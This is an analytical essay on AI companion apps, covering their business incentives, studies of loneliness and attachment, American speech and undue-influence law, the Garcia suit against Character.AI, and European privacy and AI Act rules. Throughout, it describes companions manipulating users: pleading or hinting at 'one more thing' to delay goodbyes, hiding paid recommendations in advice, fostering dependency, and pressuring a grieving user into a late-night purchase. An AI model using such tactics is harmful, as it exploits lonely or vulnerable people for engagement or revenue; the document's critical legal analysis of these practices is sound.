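Salvi and colleagues explain that advertising appeals to AI companies because models are expensive to run and use has grown faster than revenue. Although the industry had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", major companies have begun to experiment with sponsored content. OpenAI's advertising test, for example, can draw on past chats to choose which ads a user sees.

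The book experiment suggests that an advertisement's form matters a great deal. A sponsored item beside an answer resembles the neutral listing, which barely changed what people chose, while a paid recommendation inside the answer resembles the chatbot that nearly tripled the share choosing sponsored books. Companies that sell paid recommendations would have to let sponsors influence the advice, and users would struggle to tell which sentences a sponsor had paid for.

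Companion apps have other ways to earn money. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that Character.ai, Replika and Nomi sell monthly subscriptions, which include a longer memory for the chatbot. Users may therefore have to pay for a companion that remembers more of the relationship. Replika and Nomi also sell in-app currencies that buy extras such as AI "selfies".

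An app funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, while one funded by subscriptions mainly needs people not to cancel. Neither earns more when a lonely user makes friends and leaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and engagement targets among the likely causes of harm, and gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper's account of how these incentives lead to harm is mostly hypotheses for others to test.

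One of those hypotheses is that a companion may stay available indefinitely, whereas human relationships end or change as people move away, fall out or die. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who feared that the companion would be left alone, or erased, if the conversations stopped. This fear made the relationship hard to leave without anyone having to persuade the user of anything.

### What happens over four weeks

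Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

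On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. At the same level of use, people who talked by voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics, which counts against the idea that intimacy alone creates dependence.

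The trial cannot show that heavy use made anyone lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone going through a bad month may feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the small average changes might have come from holidays or the time of year. Platformer quotes Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the trial, calling the findings "correlations from a preliminary study". Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day overall and less than half an hour a day for the heaviest user.

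A British trial gives better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled how warmly the AI behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. In one group, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

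In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment, by contrast, grew. Over the month, people with a friendly version reported feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a colder one, and their sadness rose faster from week to week. Much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

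People became most attached to the moderately warm version of the model, and the friendliest version put some people off. Giving the model access to earlier chats did not measurably change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is surprising because companion apps charge for memory, though a month of short chats may contain little worth remembering. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

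### Benefits, and what remains unknown

Other research has found benefits. De Freitas has also found that companions can relieve loneliness, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped to prevent suicide. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice assistants can help autistic teenagers and people with limited mobility. AI has also talked people out of conspiracy theories, although other experiments show that it can talk people into believing them.

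These findings are compatible with the worrying ones. A companion may comfort someone on a bad night and still make it harder to spend the next evening with friends. Short studies are good at detecting the comfort, but any harm to friendships might take years to appear.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who have chosen an intimate companion and kept it for years. According to the Harvard Gazette, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their AI, but about 70% of the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used a companion app. Four weeks of assigned chats with ChatGPT are weak evidence of how a partner of three years might influence someone's vote, spending or marriage. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to fall in love with a machine. The experiments described here also involved adults, although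 many companion users are teenagers.

Conversation records could fill part of the gap. In a study that accompanied the four-week trial, researchers analysed more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations from 4,076 consenting users and surveyed them about how the chats made them feel. A similar study of long-term companion users could follow changes over several years, but researchers would need permission to examine some of the users' most private conversations.

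## Does the law protect people at home from unwanted influence?

American courts have decided for decades who may speak to people at home and who may stop that speech. The cases involve leaflets, junk mail, a radio broadcast and a picket line, and in most of them the law's role was to enforce a resident's refusal. This precedent helps a user who wants a companion to leave them alone, but it does less for someone who chose to use the companion and came to depend on it.

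### Who decides what comes in

The series begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943). Struthers, Ohio, a steel town where many people worked nights and slept by day, made it a crime to ring a doorbell to hand out leaflets. The mayor's court fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for ringing a doorbell to deliver an invitation to a religious meeting. The householder was more irritated than pleased by her visit. The city argued that callers woke people up and that burglars often posed as canvassers.

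The Court struck down the ordinance because the city had substituted its judgment for each householder's. Some residents wanted the leaflets, and Justice Black wrote that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it". A city could still punish a caller who ignored a resident's sign telling him to stay away.

Salesmen got less protection. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana town's ban on uninvited door-to-door selling, which police had enforced against a man offering magazine subscriptions. The Court has since given advertising more protection, so a town might find such a ban harder to defend today.

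*Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) gave the resident something close to a veto. Complaints about sexual advertisements in the post had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, and Congress let anyone who received one order the sender to stop writing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". Nobody could question the addressee's opinion of what was sexually provocative, so a householder could use the law to stop a dry goods catalogue. Congress deliberately left that judgment to the addressee. An earlier draft let the Postmaster General decide which advertisements were offensive, but the House removed that power because it looked like censorship.

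A veto is harder to justify when several people share a home. MTSU's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* notes that Justice Brennan foresaw constitutional problems if parents used the law to block mail to their eighteen-year-old children. The same problem would arise if one adult could silence an assistant the whole household uses.

*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) concerned a federal law that banned unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives from the mail, rather than letting each household decide whether to receive them. A condom manufacturer wanted to mail leaflets, some of which discussed venereal disease. The Court struck down the ban as applied to the company, reasoning that people who disliked the leaflets could throw them away and that the "short, though regular, journey from mail box to trash can" was an acceptable burden.

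The government may sometimes restrict speech that reaches people at home before they have refused it. In October 1973 a New York radio station broadcast George Carlin's monologue about words nobody could say on the air. A man complained after hearing it in his car with his young son. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled by five to four that federal regulators could penalise the station. It reasoned that radio reaches people at home, that children can easily hear it, and that a warning at the start doesn't help someone who tunes in later. Justice Stevens compared switching off after hearing the words to running away after the first blow of an assault.

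*Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) concerned protests outside the home of a doctor who performed abortions. At least six times in a month, groups of 11 to more than 40 people gathered there. The town of Brookfield, Wisconsin, responded by banning picketing "before or about" any residence. The U.S. Supreme Court read this as a ban on picketing aimed at a single house, and upheld it. Justice O'Connor wrote that there is "no right to force speech into the home of an unwilling listener". The doctor was a captive audience, meaning he had no ready way to avoid the speech. The protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors and write letters.

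Brennan, dissenting, thought the town could have limited the numbers, hours and noise without banning a lone protester with a sign. The majority assumed that the target of such a picket would not want it, and did not decide the case of a resident who had invited the picketers.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police found obscene films in a man's bedroom, protects a person's choice to view such material at home. Georgia argued that it could shield people's minds from obscenity. Justice Marshall answered that a state "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what to read or watch. But in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court refused to extend this right to a man who sold obscene material by post to willing adults.

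So the state can readily enforce a resident's refusal to listen. It can refuse on the resident's behalf mainly when the resident has no good way to refuse, and it has great difficulty overriding an adult's decision to listen.

### A companion the user invited

The closest precedent for AI companions may be *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), a case about telephone sex lines. Congress had banned indecent recorded messages for paying callers, and the government relied on *Pacifica* to defend the ban. The Court struck down the ban on messages that were indecent but not obscene. It reasoned that a person who dials a number, unlike one who turns on a radio, is not taken by surprise.

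Someone who opens an app and starts typing is much like the caller. Closing the app takes even less effort than carrying a leaflet to the bin. The captive-audience cases therefore give little support to a law that would keep AI companions from adults who want them, and *Stanley* counts against such a law.

I doubt that courts would treat users as captive because they depend on a companion, and they would be right not to. The doctor could not make the protesters go away, but a dependent user can close the app, however painful that may be. O'Connor did describe the doctor as "figuratively, and perhaps literally, trapped", and accepted that the pressure on him was partly psychological. The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots also suggests that people can grow more attached to a companion while enjoying it less. But if attachment counted as captivity, a state could use the same reasoning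 against a preacher, a television serial or a video game that people found hard to give up.

The doctrine is more useful when the companion starts the conversation. Suppose an app notifies its user each evening that her companion misses her. She invited the companion, but she may not want these messages. A statute modelled on *Rowan* could let her order the company to stop sending them, without anyone having to decide whether they were manipulative. In *Rowan*, the Court let Congress give householders a right to stop mail that they could have thrown away, which would help answer a company's objection that the user can already silence notifications on her phone.

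### Three things the user did not invite

Suppose a woman asks her AI companion which mattress to buy, and it recommends one whose manufacturer has paid the company that runs the companion. She invited the companion into her home for advice, but it is also advertising to her. She can't use a right to refuse advertising until she knows she is receiving it, so the company has to disclose the payment first.

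Disclosure may not be enough, since a "Sponsored" label barely changed what people chose in the e-book experiment. A *Rowan*-style rule would go further and let her refuse all paid recommendations, without an official having to judge whether the mattress was any good. The company might charge her more to make up for the lost revenue, and legislators would have to decide whether to allow that.

A companion's plea not to leave is a simpler case, because the user has already refused further conversation by saying goodbye. In *Frisby*, O'Connor quoted an earlier opinion to argue that a caller has no right to put "a foot in the door" and demand to be heard. A court might consider the burden on the user as slight as the one in *Bolger*, since a companion cannot physically hold a door open, but in *Bolger* nobody had yet refused the mail. A law that required a companion to say goodbye and then stop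 would enforce the user's decision to leave.

Such a law would work better than a ban on begging, which would not cover the most effective reply in the farewell experiments, the hint about "one more thing". It would still be hard to draft, because "I should go" sometimes means that the speaker would like to be persuaded to stay, and because the law would need an exception for users who seemed to be in danger.

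A companion's personality may also change overnight. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and many users complained that their partners had become cold or unrecognisable. The company later restored the feature for existing customers. The captive-audience cases protect people from unwanted speech, so they do not help users who lost speech they wanted. *Stanley* does not help much either, since a right to read a book at home does not oblige a publisher to keep printing it. An order to preserve the old personality might even violate the company's right not to speak.

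In *Rowan*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that a householder need not keep checking whether a mailer had changed its material enough to make it acceptable. By the same reasoning, a user who has told an AI companion not to flirt, or not to recommend sponsored products, should not have to repeat the instruction after every update.

### Pressure from someone the user trusts

Private law has an older remedy for people who make a bad bargain because they trusted the wrong person. Under section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, undue influence is unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. A victim can cancel an agreement that resulted from undue influence.

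English courts presume undue influence if the claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party then has to show that she acted freely. In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave almost everything she owned to its head, without independent advice. The Court of Appeal thought she had been entitled to recover what remained of her money, but she lost because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue.

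*Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) shows how an American court identified unfair persuasion. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, and he had gone about forty hours without sleep when two school officials came to his flat. They told him to resign immediately or face dismissal and publicity. A state appeals court let him try to undo the resignation. It listed signs of excessive pressure, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to get advice.

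Suppose a widower's AI companion tells him at two in the morning that he can keep their memories safe by buying a $500 lifetime subscription before dawn. The hour, the deadline and the lack of advice all resemble *Odorizzi*. He could argue that the company had advertised the companion as a friend who cared about him. The company would answer that he knew he was talking to software and that he trusted a fictional character, not a business. That is an unattractive answer from a company that created the character and kept the $500, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

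If the companion pressed him to buy from someone else, the *Restatement* would protect a seller who relied on the deal in good faith and had no reason to know of the undue influence. An ordinary shop could use that defence, but a sponsor that had paid for the recommendation and knew how the companion delivered it would have more difficulty.

The doctrine of undue influence lets courts undo particular transactions, such as contracts, gifts and wills. It cannot give back the hours someone spent with an AI companion or the friends they stopped seeing, and few people would sue over a monthly subscription.

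The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule, which dates from the 1970s, covers most consumer sales of $25 or more that a seller makes in person at the buyer's home. The buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day, and the seller must explain this right and supply a cancellation form. The buyer does not have to give a reason, let alone prove anything about trust or pressure.

The rule generally applies even if the buyer invited the salesman, so it is a better model for companions than the captive-audience cases, where an invitation usually defeats the claim. A person at home cannot easily walk away from a sales pitch or compare prices. A companion's user may find it even harder to say no because the pitch comes from something that feels like a friend.

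The existing rule does not cover sales made entirely online, so legislators would have to extend it. A three-day right to cancel would suit the widower's subscription but work poorly for a two-dollar AI "selfie", which falls below the price threshold and which the buyer has already seen. Many people might not cancel anyway. In the e-book experiment, most people kept their books after learning about the sponsorship.

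### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American lawsuit about a companion's influence concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the character asked him to stay faithful and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that the app was a defective product and that the company had known about the risks.

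The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of its young male customers. But she thought the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's replies.

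Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, leaving the question open. She also did not decide whether the First Amendment would defeat Garcia's claims if the output was speech. Nor did she decide whether the app had caused the boy's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

She also ruled that product liability law could apply to defects in the app but not to the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its makers had programmed the characters with human mannerisms.

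Rinkerman reports that in July 2025 Conway refused to certify her ruling for an early appeal. Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed what she said about speech. The same week, the parties to a Colorado lawsuit over the death of another Character.AI user told the court they had reached an agreement in principle.

Many other lawsuits could raise the issue again. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that lawyers expected lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had led people to kill or otherwise harm themselves to grow from about two dozen to at least 50. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling in a case over a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge decided only that the case could proceed without waiting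 for related state cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### The case for free speech

Many free-speech lawyers think Conway made a serious mistake. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group, supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls AI an important way to find information and create knowledge, and argues that her decision departs from a tradition of protecting new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling.

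They point out that a chatbot produces words, and that the Supreme Court has already protected films, video games and the way social media companies arrange other people's posts. They say it doesn't matter that the chatbot has no rights, because its users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a system in which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court did this to protect the addressees, without deciding whether the foreign publishers had any rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument that restricting a chatbot's output would interfere with its users' freedom to receive information.

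The critics also warn that if a chatbot's answers were not speech, a government could forbid it to criticise the president or require it to recommend a religion. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give.

The state also cannot regulate speech merely because it influences people. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes an Illinois ruling in a case where plaintiffs called the game platform Roblox addictive. The judge responded that constitutional protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

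Conway's reply relied on a separate opinion by Justice Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI without knowing what the AI will decide. The question is reasonable for an automatically sorted feed, but it is a weak basis for denying that a conversation is speech. Character Technologies chose to offer fictional characters that talk, and its users plainly understood the words. I think the critics are right, and the danger of government control over answers is a strong reason for courts to agree.

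The better reply is that a listener's right belongs to the listener. *Martin* protected people who wanted the leaflet and also let others turn the visitor away. A company that relies on its users' right to hear a companion cannot easily use that right to justify keeping the companion talking after users say goodbye, or hiding who paid for its advice. Goldman thinks words are obviously speech, but even he was uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted and had harmed himself.

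Speech can be unlawful, as fraud and threats are. If courts recognised a companion's output as speech, they would examine rules restricting it more carefully, but the company would not win every case.

### Which rules could survive?

*Frisby* sets out two tests for restrictions on speech. A law that singles out speech for its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn, and few laws pass this test. A law that regulates the time, place or manner of speech regardless of content need only be narrowly tailored to a significant interest and leave people other good ways to communicate.

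A ban on companions telling adults "I love you" would regulate content. A general ban on manipulative replies would too, because an official would have to judge the content of each reply. An American court would probably be suspicious of a law as broad as the EU's ban on some manipulative AI. But a limit on how often an app may send unprompted messages applies regardless of their content. A rule that a companion must stop when the user says goodbye is nearly as neutral, since it depends on what the user said and not on the merits of the companion's reply.

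Courts have treated some features of social media as design. In February 2026 a federal judge in California let a Kentucky school district take claims against Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat to trial (Barnes, 2026, *Federal Court Clears Kentucky School District's Claims Against Major Social Media Companies*). A state court also rejected a First Amendment argument for dismissing claims over infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications (State AG Report, *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*). These rulings let the claims proceed but do not establish that the companies are liable.

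Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He also argues that how a developer designs an app is itself expression. His objection is strong for one of the features in Garcia's complaint, a character's human mannerisms. These consist largely of what the character says and how it says it, so a court that ordered a company to remove them would be rewriting the character.

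The objection is weaker for age checks. Goldman argued that the First Amendment never allows the government to require them online, but the Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). That ruling concerned material that states may keep from children, so it does not settle whether a state could require age checks for companions that do not produce such material.

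Required disclosures raise a separate problem because they force a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertisements. A notice that a recommendation is sponsored fits that description well. A warning that companions cause loneliness would not, because the four-week trial of ChatGPT did not establish this.

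Legislators have the most freedom to regulate sponsorship itself. Commercial speech has less constitutional protection than other speech, and misleading advertisements have none. *Bolger* suggests that a paid recommendation is still an advertisement when it comes in the middle of a long, affectionate conversation, although a company might argue otherwise. The condom manufacturer's leaflets included a serious discussion of venereal disease, but the Court still classed them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to the company's products and had an economic motive.

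## Do other countries already treat a personal device as private space?

In 2008 Germany's highest court created a right that protects the computer itself. Italy had already classed hacking as an offence against the home, and European Union law describes a user's device as part of the user's private sphere. American judges, by contrast, have mostly protected digital records by comparing them with older things, such as houses, letters and journals.

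### Why the German court went beyond the home

In December 2006 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia authorised its domestic intelligence office to break into computers secretly, for example by installing spyware. A journalist, a member of the left-wing party Die Linke and three people from a law firm challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008*.

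The judges first asked whether existing rights were enough. Article 13 of the German constitution protects the home, including against equipment that reveals what happens inside, much as *Kyllo* does. But agents who enter a laptop through a network do not enter anyone's living space, and they often do not know where the laptop is. The secrecy of telecommunications protects messages in transit, but not those a person keeps after they arrive. A third right lets people control the use of their personal data, but the judges thought it suited separate acts of data collection and did not reflect how much an intruder learns from a whole system.

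Germany's Federal Constitutional Court filled the gap in 2008 with a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The right covers any system that can hold enough varied personal data to reveal essential parts of someone's life. The court's examples included mobile phones and "electronic assistants", which then meant pocket organisers, though the description fits today's assistants well. Because the right protects integrity as well as confidentiality, the state interferes with it as soon as it gains access that lets it use the system's functions, even if it has read nothing.

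The state may infiltrate a system to prevent harm only if specific facts point to a danger to life, limb or liberty, or to the foundations of the state or of human existence. It normally needs a judge's order. In *Trojaner II* (2025), the same court barred detectives from using spyware to intercept messages on a suspect's device when the offence carries a maximum sentence of three years or less. An American judge can issue an ordinary search warrant for a much less serious crime.

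These conditions apply only to secret infiltration. German police who openly seize a phone, or who demand records from a provider, work under looser rules. In 2009 the court held that the constitution protects emails on a provider's server, but that police can seize them under ordinary search law. Investigators who want an AI companion's chat log may therefore be able to get it by seizing the phone or going to the provider, without secretly infiltrating a device.

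The new right also covers only a system that users regard as their own and expect to control, which describes a phone better than an AI company's server. The court reduced this problem in 2016 by interpreting the right to protect data on outside servers that people reasonably expect to remain confidential. Even so, the right belongs to the person whose system the police enter, and the judges explained in *Trojaner II* that it does not protect people who merely exchange messages with that person.

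### What even a judge cannot authorise

German law also recognises a core of private life that the state may not use as evidence, however strong its reasons. This core includes feelings, reflections and highly personal experiences, and the Federal Constitutional Court has said that diary-like notes on a computer may qualify. Investigators who collect such material must delete it. American law has no equivalent protection, even for diaries.

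A long conversation with an AI companion about a bereavement could plausibly belong to this core, but a confession to a robbery probably would not, because the court generally excludes conversations directly linked to crime.

German law still protects a device less than a home. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) compared the two in a case about the federal police's counter-terrorism powers. When police bug a home, they must presume that conversations between close confidants are off limits, and must stop recording if a conversation turns out to be highly private. The judges reasoned that spyware gives access to everything or nothing, so police may copy a system's contents even if they will probably pick up intimate material, as long as they filter out what they technically can. An independent body must then remove the rest before investigators see it.

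German law tries to stop anyone from overhearing a couple in bed, but it lets an official read a person's chats with an AI companion to decide whether they were too private to read. This is uncomfortable, but somebody has to read a chat that mixes evidence with intimate matters. Germany gives that job to someone other than the detective, which deals with a problem that American judges have yet to solve.

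German courts also treat new messages differently from old ones. According to heise online's *BGH ruling*, the Federal Court of Justice held that an order to intercept current communications does not let police read earlier chats on the device. For those, they need an order for a covert online search, which has stricter conditions. Earlier chats with an AI companion may cover several years.

### Italy's computer home

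Article 615-ter of the Italian Penal Code, which dates from 1993, punishes anyone who enters a protected computer system without authority, or who stays there against the express or tacit will of the person entitled to keep them out (quoted in *Polizia Moderna*, the state police magazine). Parliament put it among the offences against the inviolability of the home. In 2019 the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, recalled that the article's drafters regarded computer systems as an extension of the space that the constitution protects around a person. In a 1999 judgment quoted by Florindi (2009) in *Il reato di accesso abusivo*, the court called the protected space a *domicilio informatico*, or computer home.

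The article binds private people, including spouses, as well as officials. In another case from 2019, a man used his wife's password to get into her Facebook account, read her chats and then changed the password. The court held that his access was unlawful even if she had once told him the password, because he was acting against her will. Someone who opened a spouse's companion app to read about the marriage would be in a similar legal position.

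In 2011 the court's joint chambers, which settle disagreements among its judges, held that even authorised users of a system commit the offence if they break the conditions its owner has set. The rule resembles the limited licence in *Jardines*, but it does not require a physical intrusion.

The comparison with a home has critics in Italy. Pecorella objects that article 615-ter protects only systems with security measures, whereas a home would deserve protection without conditions, even with its door open. The article also covers military and public health systems, which are not anyone's private space.

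A computer home may have no clear location either. The Corte di Cassazione (2015) ruled that when the intruder and the server are in different cities, the offence takes place where the intruder is. Consiglio, in *Sentenza Cassazione N. 17325 del 26 marzo 2015*, describes what the article protects as an "ideal space" for a person's digital contents. That description suits a companion that its user carries from room to room and whose memory is stored in a data centre. But it does not help her much against the company, which is not breaking in when it reads logs on its own server. She would have a better argument if an app searched files on her phone without her permission.

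### A laptop in a Spanish repair shop

Spain's Supreme Court recognised a right to one's own virtual environment in 2013. Spanish law already protected the messages, photographs and documents on a computer, but each kind separately, and the judges thought it made more sense to treat them as a whole. The right covers all the electronic information that people generate through technology, even unknowingly or unwillingly. The American third-party doctrine, by contrast, depends on whether people shared the information knowingly and willingly.

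Spain's parliament put much of this into the criminal procedure code in 2015. Even with a warrant to search a home, police may open the computers and phones they find there only if a judge has separately authorised it and given reasons. They also need the judge's authorisation to get data that the device can reach on another system. In an emergency they may go ahead, but must tell the judge within 24 hours. The American bookkeeper whose assistant could open her email and bank account would have a much clearer rule to rely on there.

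In *Trabajo Rueda v. Spain* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a warrantless police search of a computer that its owner had handed over for repair. The man had left it at a shop in Seville, where a technician opened some files to test it, found child sexual abuse material and told the police. Spain's Constitutional Court had upheld the search as urgent. The European Court disagreed because the police already had the computer, it was not connected to the internet, and a judge could have authorised the search fairly quickly.

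The court relied on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence in a single sentence. Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does the same but replaces "correspondence" with "communications". European judges therefore have less need to show that a phone is like a house, because the same right covers both.

That right is sometimes less demanding than Germany's rule on spyware. In *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone after customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. The EU's Court of Justice held that police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority before trying to access a phone, but it refused to limit such searches to serious crimes.

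### Companies that reach into a device

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 comes closest to making the device itself a private place. Its preamble describes users' equipment, and any information stored on it, as part of their private sphere. Article 5(3) requires the user's informed consent before anyone stores information on a device or reads what is already there. The main exceptions are sending a communication and providing a service the user has explicitly requested.

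Most Europeans know this rule from cookie banners, but it also applies to an AI app that scans the photographs on a phone. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

The directive also covers voice assistants. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in 2021 guidelines that a speaker's false wake is not valid consent. A provider that discovers a recording made after a false wake should delete it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. In *Garner*, by contrast, Amazon defeated the owners' claims partly because it had disclosed that false wakes happened.

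The directive is less useful once a conversation has left the phone. A user who types a question has requested the service, so the company needs no separate consent to send the question to its server. What the company does next falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed splitting the device rule as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR would govern access to personal data on an individual's device, and the ePrivacy rule would still cover other information. Companies would still need consent by default, but two new exceptions would let them measure the audience of their own service in aggregate and keep a service or device secure without it. Websites would have to let users refuse with one click and could not ask again for six months.

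These exceptions are fairly narrow, and would not let a companion app read a diary on the phone to choose advertisements. The change of principle may matter more. A company must now ask before it enters the device, whatever information it finds there. Under the proposal, it would first have to work out whether the information was personal to know which law applied. The judges in *Kyllo* and *Riley* wanted to avoid this kind of sorting.

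### Manipulation and "significant harm"

The EU also regulates influence directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

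Under both bans, a regulator must show that the system distorts people's behaviour, but not that the company intended it to. The harm condition is much harder to meet. When a companion delays one goodbye by hinting at "one more thing", the user loses too little time for anyone to call it significant harm. A regulator would have to show what happens when the companion does this every night for two years, and no experiment has lasted that long.

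A report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticises the Act's harm condition for often excluding psychological harm. It recommends that the Act recognise dependency and emotional manipulation even without physical harm. The criticism goes too far as a reading of the law, because the Act's preamble expressly mentions psychological health and financial interests, and refers to harm that builds up over time. It is stronger as a prediction about enforcement, because officials can document financial loss far more easily than the loss of a friendship.

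The clinic's students tested three services by posing as vulnerable users. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young people but still raised concerns. The students observed what the services did in particular conversations and did not measure how many users came to harm.

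In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a thesis that uses AI companions as a case study, Boine (2025) argues that EU law relies on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will. As a result, she argues, its ban on manipulation misses a wide range of practices.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may cover some of these practices. It forbids traders to mislead or unduly influence consumers in ways that distort their economic decisions, and it has no significant-harm condition. Under the Commission's guidance, a decision to keep using an online service can count as an economic decision. The directive could therefore apply to a paid app that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye, or to advice that hides a sponsor. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC consider the directive outdated for digital services and want a new Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive design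 and exploitative personalisation.

### Regulating the companion itself

In February 2023, before the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the regulator found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had done too little to check users' ages.

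To make these findings, the regulator only had to examine Luka's documents and sign-up process, not prove that Replika had manipulated or harmed anyone. That makes privacy law a practical tool against a companion company, but a limited one, because a company could correct its privacy policy, check ages properly and still design a companion that pleads with adults to stay.

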